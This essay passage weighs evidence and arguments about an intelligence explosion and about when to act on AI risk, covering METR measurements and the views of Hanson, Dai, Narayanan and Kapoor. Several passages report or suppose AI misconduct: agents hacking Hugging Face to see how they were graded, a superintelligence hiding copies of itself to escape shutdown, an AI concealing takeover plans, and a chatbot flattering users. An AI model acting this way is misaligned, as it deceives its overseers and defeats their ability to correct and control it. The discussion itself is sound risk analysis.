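3. Bottlenecks, such as a shortage of computers, don't stop this.
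4. One project pulls far ahead of the rest.

If many projects took off side by side, there would still be an explosion, but none of them would have a decisive strategic advantage.

### What would make growth explode?

Bostrom's formula says that the rate of improvement equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance. It leaves open how the effort and the difficulty change as AI gets better. A simple model puts both changes into one number, *k*:

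dI/dt = I^k

Here *I* is how intelligent the AI is, and dI/dt is how fast that is rising. If research effort grows in proportion to *I* and the difficulty stays the same, *k* is 1. If the difficulty grows too, *k* is lower. So *k* tells us whether AI becomes useful for research faster than research becomes hard. Starting from I = 1, the model gives these values:

| *k* | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
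|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 2.25 | 4 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 2.72 | 7.39 |
| 1.5 | 1.78 | 4 | No finite value |

For *k* = 1.5 the solution is *I* = 1/(1 − *t*/2)², where *t* is the time in years. *I* reaches 16 after 1.5 years and 400 after 1.9 years, and becomes infinite after two. Nothing real becomes infinite, so the model must fail before then, when the AI reaches a physical limit or runs out of something it needs.

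Another way to understand *k* is to look at doublings. Suppose each doubling of AI's ability makes research twice as fast, but the next doubling takes one and a half times as much work. If one doubling takes 12 months, the next takes 9, the one after that takes less than 7, and infinitely many would fit into four years. This corresponds to a *k* of about 1.4. If research instead gets one and a half times as fast while the work doubles, *k* is about 0.6. The doublings then take 12, 16 and 21 months, so the process slows down even though AI is still improving AI.

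The table also shows that *k* is hard to measure early on. After six months the three curves are within 15% of each other, although one of them is about to explode. Intelligence also has no natural unit, an objection Benthall (2015) raises to Bostrom's formula in *Don't Fear the Reaper*. If we measured intelligence by the logarithm of *I*, the curve for the middle row of the table would be a straight line.

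### The argument in principle

The philosopher David Chalmers gave a careful version of the case for an explosion in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He argues that people will build AI as intelligent as humans, which will lead to AI more intelligent than any human, and in turn to AI as far beyond us as we are beyond mice. He allows that something could prevent this, such as a disaster or a decision not to go ahead.

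Chalmers's argument depends on a proportionality thesis, that more intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent machines. If each machine can build another that is 10% more intelligent than itself, the 25th successor is about 11 times as intelligent as the original. But a designer who is 10% better may not produce a machine that is 10% better, because the easy improvements may already have been made. Chalmers recognizes that diminishing returns could defeat the argument, which shows what follows if the gains in design ability are large enough but doesn't establish that they are.

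In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), David Thorstad argues that sustained explosive growth is an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence. He also gives reasons to expect the opposite, including physical limits and the tendency of good ideas to become harder to find. He cites an estimate that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

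That example is less discouraging for the intelligence explosion than it sounds. Chip density doubled roughly twenty times, so each doubling took only about 15% more researchers than the one before. If each doubling had also made researchers more than 15% more productive, better chips could have sustained that pace without more researchers. But Thorstad also points out that exponential growth in computing power has brought only roughly linear gains in things like chess ratings. Whether either pattern holds for AI research is an empirical question.

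Benthall looks at recalcitrance directly, because nothing explodes if it rises as fast as the effort. He takes prediction, which is part of almost any intelligent task, and lists the ways a machine could get better at it:

- It could calculate more accurately, but no calculation is better than a perfect one.
- It could calculate faster, but only up to the limit of its hardware.
- It could start with better assumptions, but without data it has no intelligent way to choose them.
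- It could get better data, but for that it has to interact with the world.

Benthall's argument is a good one against a machine that becomes brilliant just by thinking about itself, without new hardware or data. But AI companies buy hardware and collect data all the time. Benthall also shows that accuracy and speed have limits, but not that those limits are anywhere near human ability. He says the argument isn't decisive, but he still concludes that people should worry about access to data instead. That goes too far, because steady progress could also take machines well past human ability.

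### Two of Cegłowski's objections

In his 2016 talk, Cegłowski notes that the successful AI systems of the time came from training fairly simple neural networks on huge amounts of data. He argues that a trained network is opaque and has no part that a program could repeatedly adjust to improve it, short of retraining it on even more data. He also compares self-improvement to brain surgery. A surgeon can't find the part of their own brain that is good at surgery, operate on it, and repeat this until they are the greatest surgeon who ever lived. Artificial minds may be just as interconnected as ours.

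Gray thought that computing ability could feed self-improvement all the same, with doubling times closer to weeks than to years.

The brain surgery objection works against Cegłowski's own robot, which spends a weekend optimizing itself, but it is weak against the way laboratories use AI. A model can write training code and run experiments for its successor without understanding any of its own connections, much as a surgeon can train better surgeons. The argument from actual AI holds up better, because companies still improve AI mainly by training, which takes time and many computers. But the gains no longer come only from larger collections of human data. In reinforcement learning, a model tries things and is rewarded when it succeeds. This has driven much of the recent progress in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

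Gray was right that self-improvement doesn't need brain surgery. But the doubling times are less well supported, since even the length of the software tasks AI can do takes months to double, not weeks.

### How much AI research can AI do?

That measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced it as the *time horizon*. METR pays skilled people to do tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve to the model's success rate, which falls as the tasks take people longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore indicates how hard the tasks are, and the model may take more or less than two hours to do them.

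*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months, or grow tenfold in a year. Public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. In January, METR (2026) had put the doubling time at about 196 days for its whole record, or 165 days for models released since 2023 on its older set of tasks. Doubling times have therefore been getting shorter, as they would if *k* were above 1. When METR first looked for this in March 2025, it found that a steady exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, a curve that goes to infinity at a fixed date (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*).

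The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. This changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth was therefore easy to achieve, but this doesn't apply to the latest growth, which happened among tasks that take many hours.

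A more serious problem is that METR's standard tasks are self-contained and have clear answers, unlike much of research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Even a model that could carry out any experiment would be no more than a good assistant to scientists if it couldn't tell which experiments were worth doing.

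Reports from inside the companies fit this description. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's agents produce more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had built an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that by November OpenAI's agents finished, without help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed three quarters of the complex coding tasks in one area.

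In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) thinks such figures should change people's forecasts. For the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, estimates based on benchmarks are 33 times as long as what OpenAI measured in its own work and 41 times as long as what Google measured. The 80% standard is harsh for an assistant when a person can discard a bad result and ask again, but it is fair for a loop that runs without people, because errors add up. If a project has ten steps and AI gets each right 80% of the time, all ten go right only about 11% of the time. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the companies' internal tasks may be impossible for anyone, which would make AI look worse than it is.

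AI can do a large part of AI research, and that part is growing quickly. Replacing human researchers altogether would take judgment that the models haven't yet shown.

### Are the gains feeding back?

A year ago it was easy to argue that the intelligence explosion was poorly supported. In November 2025, El Louadi published a criticism of *AI 2027* and of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He wrote that none of the prerequisites of an explosion had appeared. By his account, attempts at self-improvement brought modest gains for a cycle or two and then leveled off, people had come up with every major design, and performance rose smoothly as companies spent more on computers. He also thought returns were falling, since yearly research spending had risen from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion while the yearly gain on MMLU, a well-known multiple-choice test, had dropped from 16.1 points to 3.6.

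The last comparison is weak because gains have to shrink as test scores approach 100%. His broader claim was reasonable when he made it, but it has quickly become outdated.

The best evidence against it is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed employees about fifteen times and studied internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures. On a score that combines many benchmarks, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (plausible range 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

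Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why doubling the pace of overall progress takes a much larger speedup in research work. Models improve partly because companies train them on more computers, which AI researchers don't control. For overall progress to double, the part that comes from better methods has to go perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both people's work and computers for experiments. If the two matter equally, and the supply of computers grows as before, the work has to speed up by the square of that figure, or about four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra's guess for today is about ten times. Anthropic's staff put it at about twelve. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the study and didn't see the unpublished evidence.

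Nor has anyone else outside Anthropic, and that is the main reason for caution. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. Other methods of analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. The estimate is also for well-specified tasks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, separately found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics. Progress on research taste might not have sped up at all.

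El Louadi would still be right to say that nobody has shown an AI improving itself for long without human help. But better AI now very probably helps produce better AI, a claim he treated as having no evidence.

### Why a faster pace is not yet a self-sustaining loop

A feedback loop can exist and still be too weak to sustain itself, as in the example where the doublings took 12, 16 and 21 months. If Anthropic worked at exactly twice its old pace for ten years, its progress would be extraordinary but not an explosion. To identify an explosion, we would need to see the pace double and then double again, and to rule out more computers as the cause. Laboratories buy more computers every year, which can keep progress fast even if the loop would die out by itself.

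Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, therefore asks whether progress would keep accelerating with a fixed supply of computers. He divides the loop into stages:

better AI → more research labor → more total research effort → better AI

He thinks METR's findings are most informative about the step from better AI to research labor, because a moderate improvement in the models added far more useful labor than he had expected.

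They are less informative about whether extra labor increases total research effort. Ideas about training need testing, and a three-week test run takes three weeks however quickly an AI came up with the idea. A commenter on a post by METR's Thomas Kwa describes a similar limit. If half of a researcher's time goes to work other than coding, and nothing can replace that work, then even instant coding can at most double the researcher's output. Some economists have argued that a shortage of computers would stop extra labor from helping much. Davidson thinks a doubled pace rules out that strong view, but a shortage could still become a serious obstacle later. Some new methods may also work only in larger training runs than anyone has yet done.

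The step from research effort to better AI is the least certain. Part of the recent speed-up came from reinforcement learning, which made progress easier for a while. If similar discoveries keep coming, that speed-up is a good sign for the returns to research. But if reinforcement learning was a lucky find that laboratories will soon exhaust, the speed-up is little guide to the next few years.

Davidson gives no value for *k*. He considers the report moderate evidence for an explosion and writes that it "could go either way". Mowshowitz (2026) is more alarmed in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), and stresses METR's conclusion that it observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This matters because Thorstad and Benthall expected both. But a bottleneck that appears only at five times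 the old pace could not be observed at twice the old pace, just as the curves in the table are hard to tell apart after six months.

Davidson also estimates that fully automating AI research would make progress two to three times as fast even if the feedback loop never sustained itself, and he doesn't think we could handle that pace.

### Would one project get away from the rest?

In the growth model, how much a head start matters depends heavily on *k*. Suppose a rival follows the same curve as the leader, six months behind. With *k* = 0.5, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as the rival after one year and 1.3 times after two, so its relative lead slowly shrinks. With *k* = 1, the leader stays 1.65 times as capable. With *k* = 1.5, it is more than twice as capable after one year and 36 times as capable after 1.9 years. In that case, a few months' head start could be decisive, as Bostrom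 feared.

In practice the rival can also hire the leader's staff, study its products or steal its methods. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers", so it evidently thinks a rival could use what it knows. OpenAI, too, reports that its research has become faster. But a leader could widen the gap by keeping its best model to itself, and outsiders would find this hard to notice. Of the four claims, this one has the least evidence. Kokotajlo tried to defend it for the case of gradual progress, but gave up.

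### What the forecasting record adds

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that most groups had underestimated AI progress, although critics often describe predictions of very capable AI as hype. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd also underestimated it. He had expected models to solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard problems, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

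The record looks less one-sided over a shorter period. Epoch AI checked a survey of forecasts for 2025 and found that the median forecast for FrontierMath was nearly exact, at 40% against an actual score of 40.7%. The median for a test of hacking skill was 20 percentage points too low. People who expected an explosion soon have predicted faster progress than has occurred. In *AI 2027*, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence within 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, an estimate they later raised to about 75%.

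AI progress has therefore fallen between what the skeptics predicted and what the scenario predicted, and somewhat closer to the scenario than most people expected. This is a good reason to distrust anyone who is sure that an intelligence explosion is decades away. It isn't direct evidence that an explosion will happen, because a forecaster can be wrong about next year's test scores and right that research will hit a bottleneck. Todd's scores also have no bearing on whether people could recover from a disaster, for instance, which was the main point on which some superforecasters disagreed with Carlsmith about AI risk.

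### Which other risks rise with the same evidence?

The intelligence explosion and the nearer dangers are logically separate, but some of the evidence for an explosion is also evidence for some of those dangers. A model that can do a day's programming without help is better at both AI research and breaking into computers. This evidence is especially relevant to hacking, because a computer can check whether an attack worked, and AI has improved fastest at tasks where it can learn from automatic checks. METR's results should therefore make us more worried about cyberattacks even if we put the chance of an explosion at zero.

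The link to biological weapons is looser. Designing a new pathogen requires scientific judgment that the models still lack, and experiments with living cells are slow. If models learned to choose good research directions, though, we should worry more about both novel weapons and an intelligence explosion. We should also worry more that people will become unnecessary, since AI researchers are among the hardest workers to replace.

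The evidence on an intelligence explosion also bears on the risk of losing control of AI, because people check less of the research as AI does more of it, and a misaligned model could influence its successors. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but says the models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

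Other worries about AI depend little on whether an intelligence explosion happens. A chatbot can flatter a desperate person, and a government can use AI to read everyone's messages, even if AI never becomes good at research.

Evidence for an explosion should also alarm us more than evidence against one should reassure us. If somebody showed that a shortage of computers would limit the loop to three times the old pace, we could worry less about a sudden superintelligence, but no less about hackers, who are already using existing models to break into companies.

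## If no explosion is coming, why not wait?

Someone can agree that AI might do great harm without an intelligence explosion and still think that most work on preventing it should wait. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who had debated the subject with Yudkowsky, argued this in 2017. He accepted that AI will deserve a lot of attention eventually, but he thought a large effort by society now makes sense mainly for people who expect a local explosion, or "foom", in which one small project suddenly overtakes the rest of the world. If he is right, people who stop expecting foom can still consistently worry about AI, but they lose the main reason to start early.

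Hanson expects extremely fast growth, but he doesn't expect one project to leave all the others behind. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a 2023 statement in which he predicts that, sometime in the next few centuries, the world economy will go through a transition lasting roughly a decade. After that, it may double every few months instead of every fifteen years.

### The case for waiting

*Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (Hanson, 2022) compares AIs to organizations. Firms, cities and armies are more powerful than any individual and, in Hanson's view, smarter too, but law, competition, social norms and politics keep most of them tolerable. Other armies limit what an army can do, and employers have to treat people well enough that they don't leave. Hanson expects AIs to take over many of these roles, but he also expects them to compete with each other and people to have AIs to advise them.

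Owners also have good reasons to control their own systems. If an AI that schedules taxis stopped sending them to passengers, the taxi firm would notice quickly and replace it. An AI that ran a whole firm might seize control from its investors, but investors already face that danger from human managers. Hanson thinks liability insurance is enough where a loss of control could hurt bystanders, as with cars and planes.

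People who wait learn more and have more to spend. A million dollars invested at a hypothetical 5% a year grows to about $2.65 million in 20 years. In AI Impacts' 2019 interview *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson says that engineers do study failures that have never happened, such as two parts of a nuclear plant breaking at once, but that they need a concrete design to do it. He compares early work on AI risk to asking people in the year 1000 to deal with nuclear war or social media addiction.

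Foom would undermine all of this. The leading project would have no serious rivals, its owners would have no time to react, and nobody could use what they had saved. The date would also be unpredictable. Hanson argues that if AI is two centuries away on average but will arrive in a single jump, the chance that it comes next year is about 1 in 200, which is high enough to justify preparing. If it comes through many small improvements instead, people can see that they are far from the goal. He thinks innovation usually works this way. For example, the biggest jumps in the record of the best locomotives since about 1800 make up only a small part of the total improvement.

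The other reason Hanson allowed for acting early was to keep all future generations, human or artificial, under the control of the present one. Every past generation has lost control to a later one with different values, and he didn't think this was obviously worth preventing. In 2022 he added that people who fear such changes should try to slow change in general, since AI is only one of its causes.

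But a person can want much less than that, perhaps only that machines not rob or kill people alive today. Hanson seems to have recognized this, because a Twitter poll he ran in 2017 on the reasons for concern included the failure of property rights as a third option.

### Would the usual safeguards work on AIs?

That third option is the first of four replies in Wei Dai's *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, drafted in August 2017 and published in 2019. Dai expects property rights to fail when one side is much more capable than the other, even if many AIs become powerful together. European settlers in America, for example, enforced contracts among themselves while they took land from the people who already lived there. AIs could likewise respect each other's property but not ours. Hanson could answer that AIs will develop within human institutions and depend on them, which is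 more plausible if the gap in ability opens over many decades rather than ten years.

Dai's second reply to Hanson is that if the first human-level AIs don't have the right values, competition may keep safer ones from ever catching up. Making sure that an AI has the right values, and keeps them, is likely to make it more expensive both to design and to run. One commenter objects that companies will pay for control because an uncontrollable AI is no good to anyone. This is right about obedience that the buyer can check. But if two AIs look equally obedient and one costs 20% less, competition favors the cheaper one whatever its values are.

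Another reply is that AIs may come to control most of the economy in what seems to us a short time, leaving people with a very small share even if the law protects it. The last is that superintelligent AIs might invent propaganda, cults or philosophical arguments that change what people want. Someone whose property was perfectly secure could then be talked into giving it away. This last reply would be a serious problem for Hanson, because law, norms and politics all depend on what people believe, but it assumes superintelligence.

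Owners' incentives can miss problems too. A commenter under *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* defends Hanson by saying that businesses track their revenue in great detail, so they would notice if customers left. Tracking revenue would catch the lost taxi passengers, but it wouldn't have caught GPT-4o's flattery, which users enjoyed. Another commenter answers that an AI planning a takeover wouldn't let revenue fall before it was ready.

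Insurance works badly for the largest harms. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion considers a project with a 1% chance of doing $50 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $500 billion, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is $10 billion. It would expect to profit if the project earned it $20 billion, and no insurer could cover the other $49 trillion of damage. Harms on this scale should worry people outside the company even if they develop slowly, contrary to Hanson's statement that he isn't especially threatened when someone else loses control of their firm.

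### Can people save money and talent for later?

In the discussion under Dai's post, Hanson replied that waiting is tempting if resources today can be traded for a lot more later. Dai answered that this might work for money but not for talent, since keeping a researcher off AI safety this year doesn't produce two researchers in ten years. He added that a donor's savings wouldn't be worth much either, because clear warning signs would bring in plenty of money anyway, and turning money into qualified researchers would be as hard then as it was in 2019.

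Hanson replied that there must be something we can move, whether we call it talent or resources, or there would be nothing to debate. He is right, but this only shows that talent can move between causes, as when a mathematician works on malaria instead. To move talent into the future, somebody has to train people, and Hanson told AI Impacts that building up a field long before anyone needs it is "crazy".

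Much depends on whether a large effort later can replace a long one. Dai's post drew several comments on this. One holds that solving problems is mostly a matter of total resources and not of time. Another compares the work to inventing general relativity, which 50 mediocre physicists couldn't have done in Einstein's place and 50 Einsteins wouldn't have done 50 times as fast. A third offers a rough guess from software development:

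output = time × log(number of programmers)

Under this formula, if 100 people can finish a job in six years, finishing it in four years takes 1,000 people, three years takes 10,000, and two years takes a million. Nobody has shown that safety research follows this formula, and people who join late could speed it up much more than the formula predicts. If the solution is a single insight that any small team might have, extra teams help a great deal. If twenty independent teams each have a 5% chance of finding it in a given year, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. Hanson's plan therefore looks best if safety needs one good idea, and worst if it needs a long series of results that build on each other.

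Another commenter makes an argument that supports Hanson. If foom and gradual progress are equally likely, and work on gradual progress will attract ten times as much funding once the signs are clear, today's donors should fund work on foom. Donors who accept this would give priority to the explosion even if they thought the gradual danger was just as large. The argument assumes that the later money will arrive in time to be useful.

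### How much warning is enough?

Whether safeguards would be ready in time depends on how long they take to build and how much warning people get. Every row of this table assumes that they take six years, that the warning is clear enough to persuade everyone, and that AI improves gradually without an explosion.

| Clear warning before the harm | When work starts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | At the warning | Safeguards are 2 years late |
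| 8 years | At the warning | Safeguards are ready 2 years early |
| 8 years | 3 years after the warning, because people argue about it or have to train researchers | Safeguards are 1 year late |
| 4 years | 2 years before the warning | Safeguards are ready just in time |

Hanson's conclusion depends on warning coming early enough, as well as on progress being gradual. A slow danger can give late warning if its signs are ambiguous, and people might recognize a sudden danger well before it arrives. Foom is the extreme case, in which there may be almost no warning.

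Hanson thought that a transition of about ten years would leave plenty of time for ordinary testing to find alignment problems. But if safeguards take six years to develop, people have to recognize the problem and start work within the first four, when the AIs are least like the ones that will cause the trouble. Dai feared that the necessary work involves philosophical problems that could take a century to solve, which would make it hopeless to start at a "clear 10-year warning". Hanson doubted that philosophy would help much and expected faster progress once people had real systems to work on.

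The table also shows that an early start can be small. In the last row, a two-year head start is enough. Hanson has always wanted a few people to watch for the moment when serious work should begin, and he told AI Impacts that a dozen could be fine, or perhaps a hundred. A dozen watchers might not provide the head start, though, because asking whether the work should begin is only a small part of the work.

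Hanson also argues that starting early could backfire. Enthusiasts have said for 50 years that the time has come to colonize space, and people have learned to ignore them. If thousands of people warn about AI too soon, the public may not listen when the danger is real, which would lengthen the delay in the third row. This is a good argument against confident predictions of imminent doom, but a much weaker one against quiet research. Hanson himself says the trouble comes from 100,000 fans, not 100 experts.

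### Many chances to intervene

Other critics are more optimistic about warnings because they think a dangerous AI would have to get past people several times. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct this as the "Checkpoints for Intervention Argument". Before a superintelligence could destroy humanity, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, let it have weapons of mass destruction and fail to switch it off. They could decide otherwise at each point. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a malevolent doomsday computer is "don't build one". In 2016 Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, asked whether people wouldn't notice such a machine and turn it off. Richards and colleagues add that a superintelligence would want to preserve us for as long as it needed us to make its chips and electricity.

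Swoboda and colleagues think the checkpoints that come after superintelligence are almost useless. Such a machine could earn money on financial markets, get weapons by hacking instead of waiting to be given access, and hide copies of itself before anyone tried to shut it down. They are more hopeful about the decision whether to build it, but they doubt that people will recognize a dangerous system beforehand or agree to stop. When the Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause in 2023, no laboratory joined.

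Their first objection is strong when applied to a superintelligence that already exists, but less so if progress is gradual, because people would face weaker AIs first. Automating the economy would also take years, during which governments could change their minds.

But people may not use the opportunity this argument relies on. Thousands of companies will each decide whether to automate one more department, and most of those decisions will look sensible, but no parliament will ever vote on whether to automate the economy. A checkpoint also works only if somebody knows what to check for and has the authority to stop what they find. People have to work out both beforehand, so anyone who relies on checkpoints has a reason to support some of the early work that Hanson wanted to postpone.

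### Now that the systems exist

Hanson told AI Impacts in 2019 that he thought human-level AI was at least a century away. That view was defensible at the time. Even Dai, who wanted urgent work, admitted knowing of no really good argument that AGI would arrive within a few decades. Some of Hanson's premises depended more than others on human-level AI being that far away.

| Premise | Did it depend on AI being far away? | How it looks in 2026 |
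|---|---|---|
| People will know much more later | Yes | People can already study working models, and each year of waiting uses up time |
| Savings will buy more work later | Yes | Over ten years, 5% interest adds only 63% |
| Useful safety work needs concrete systems | Only for the conclusion that the work should wait | It now supports working on the models that exist |
| Law, competition and norms restrain the powerful | No | Nobody has tested it on machines more capable than people |
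| Owners will control their own systems | No | It holds best for faults that cost the owners money |

In the same interview, Hanson said it was a "fine time now" to deal with concrete problems such as hacking and deepfakes. He also suggested a tracking system so that people would know when to start on the rest. METR's measurements provide some of that tracking, and they show AI doing a growing share of the research that produces better AI. By his own standard, then, much of the work he wanted to postpone is now due, whether or not that research leads to an explosion.

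Hanson could fairly answer that some of it is still premature. Today's models give researchers a concrete design for studying flattery or reckless hacking, but they may be a poor guide to machines far more capable than us, much as knowledge of cannons would have been a poor guide to nuclear deterrence. In the exchange with Dai, he also offered to bet against a 15% chance that human labor would be obsolete within ten years and a 35% chance within twenty. He hasn't lost that bet, but his statement that AGI "isn't remotely close" looks much weaker now.

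Hanson's 2023 statement compares AI planning to people in the year 1500 trying to control twentieth-century organizations. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* accepts that such planning would have failed, but notes that nobody in 1500 had reason to expect those organizations within a decade or two. Like Hanson, Myerson (2026) is an economist who looks to past technologies for guidance, but he argues in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* that people must try to understand AI's effects now, or they may discover the harm "only after it is too late to avert". His main worry is that AI will concentrate power and weaken political institutions, and he thinks the need for caution is greatest in the countries that adopt AI first.

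Hanson's emphasis has moved from timing to the psychology of people who worry. In September 2026 he published "Don't Other AIs", which returns to an older theme of his. Carlsmith's *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* quotes him as saying that the best single explanation of the disagreement is that some people "other" the AIs more, treating them as alien and threatening because they are different. Carlsmith grants that AI risk is about fearing an uncontrolled other, but questions whether such fear is always a vice. Hanson may be right about many people's motives, but the safeguards would still take six years to build, whatever those motives are.

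## Do the two concerns call for different policies?

Hanson wanted most work on AI risk to wait until people could see the danger more clearly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also doubt that an intelligence explosion is coming, want governments to act now. But they oppose some of the measures that matter most to people who expect an explosion, above all limits on who may have powerful AI. They explained why in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025.

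### A tool that people can control

A technology can be "normal" in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense and still transform the world, as electricity did. They predict that AI's effects will take decades, because companies have to build products around each new method and then reorganize their work around the products. Electricity hardly showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they redesigned their buildings around production lines.

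Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable indefinitely. They worry about power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, and they think people can decide how much of it a capable system gets. For example, a bank could let an AI read its accounts but not move money, and could set it to stop automatically when it does something unusual. People who fear superintelligence tend to doubt that such limits would hold, so they focus on making sure a powerful AI has the right aims.

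Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer *resilience* to *nonproliferation*. Resilience is the capacity to absorb a shock and limit the damage. Nonproliferation means restricting who can obtain powerful AI, for example through licenses for building models, export controls on chips, and bans on open models, which anyone can download and modify. They doubt that governments could enforce such rules, because the necessary knowledge is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. They also think the rules would make accidents worse. If the rules left most of the world's software relying on two or three models, a single flaw could expose all of it, as flaws in Microsoft Windows let worms spread in the 2000s. Only the few companies that owned the models could study them closely enough to find such flaws.

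They would also rather stop misuse outside the model. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the email is for marketing or fraud, so it makes more sense to improve spam filters and browsers. They would restrict dangerous materials and equipment to guard against biological weapons. The argument is strong for email, because most people who want a persuasive email want it for a harmless reason. It is weaker for advice on making a virus more transmissible, because few people need that advice and a filter in the model is a useful extra obstacle even if some experts get around it.

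### Replies and second thoughts

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses. These include the claims that people can rely on control without alignment and that policymakers can classify some risks as "speculative" and give them low priority.

Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if more research might show that it was zero all along. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements effectively ruled out a collision. Narayanan and Kapoor count catastrophic misalignment as speculative, but not nuclear war. The distinction is useful, but it isn't a reason to prepare less. A 2% chance was a good reason to keep watching the asteroid and to think about how to deflect it while its path was uncertain.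 Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to fund research that reduces the uncertainty about AI, but they are much less willing to accept burdensome precautions before that uncertainty is resolved.

Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) raises a different objection: AI is far less knowable than electricity or the internet. If so, AI is also harder to control, because a company can't set sensible limits on a system without some idea of what it might do.

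In 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents got access to the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them in an evaluation. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, write that known control methods would have prevented this. But they admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a company is developing and testing a model. They now want the law to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do, and they want standards for how the companies organize their safety work.

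This is a significant change because the original essay relied heavily on market forces. It argued that poorly controlled AI would make too many mistakes to be worth buying, but customers have no influence over an experiment inside a laboratory.

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to machine learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) defended the whole approach as correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", for instance through AI that improves itself. He takes that possibility seriously but isn't very worried about it.

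The two sides turned out to agree on more than they expected. In September 2025, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) devoted a section to why a middle ground with *AI 2027* is hard to find. Two months later, Narayanan and Kapoor and three *AI 2027* authors published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk. All of them think AI will remain a normal technology until it can do virtually everything that top humans can, faster and more cheaply. They also agree that such an AI would not be a normal technology if it were built within the next decade.

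Both sides want developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test models during and after training, and governments to hire people who understand the technology. They would keep today's AI from controlling critical systems such as nuclear weapons. They also want governments to look out for a secret intelligence explosion, which they all think would be dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor can support this without expecting one, because looking out for an explosion takes little effort and missing one could be disastrous. The two sides still disagree about what to do later. *AI 2027* predicts that other forms of control will fail as AIs become increasingly superhuman, so it treats solving alignment first as extremely important.

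### Laws that name the harm

Much of what the two groups agree on resembles a law California already had, SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect on January 1, 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first American law on the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024.

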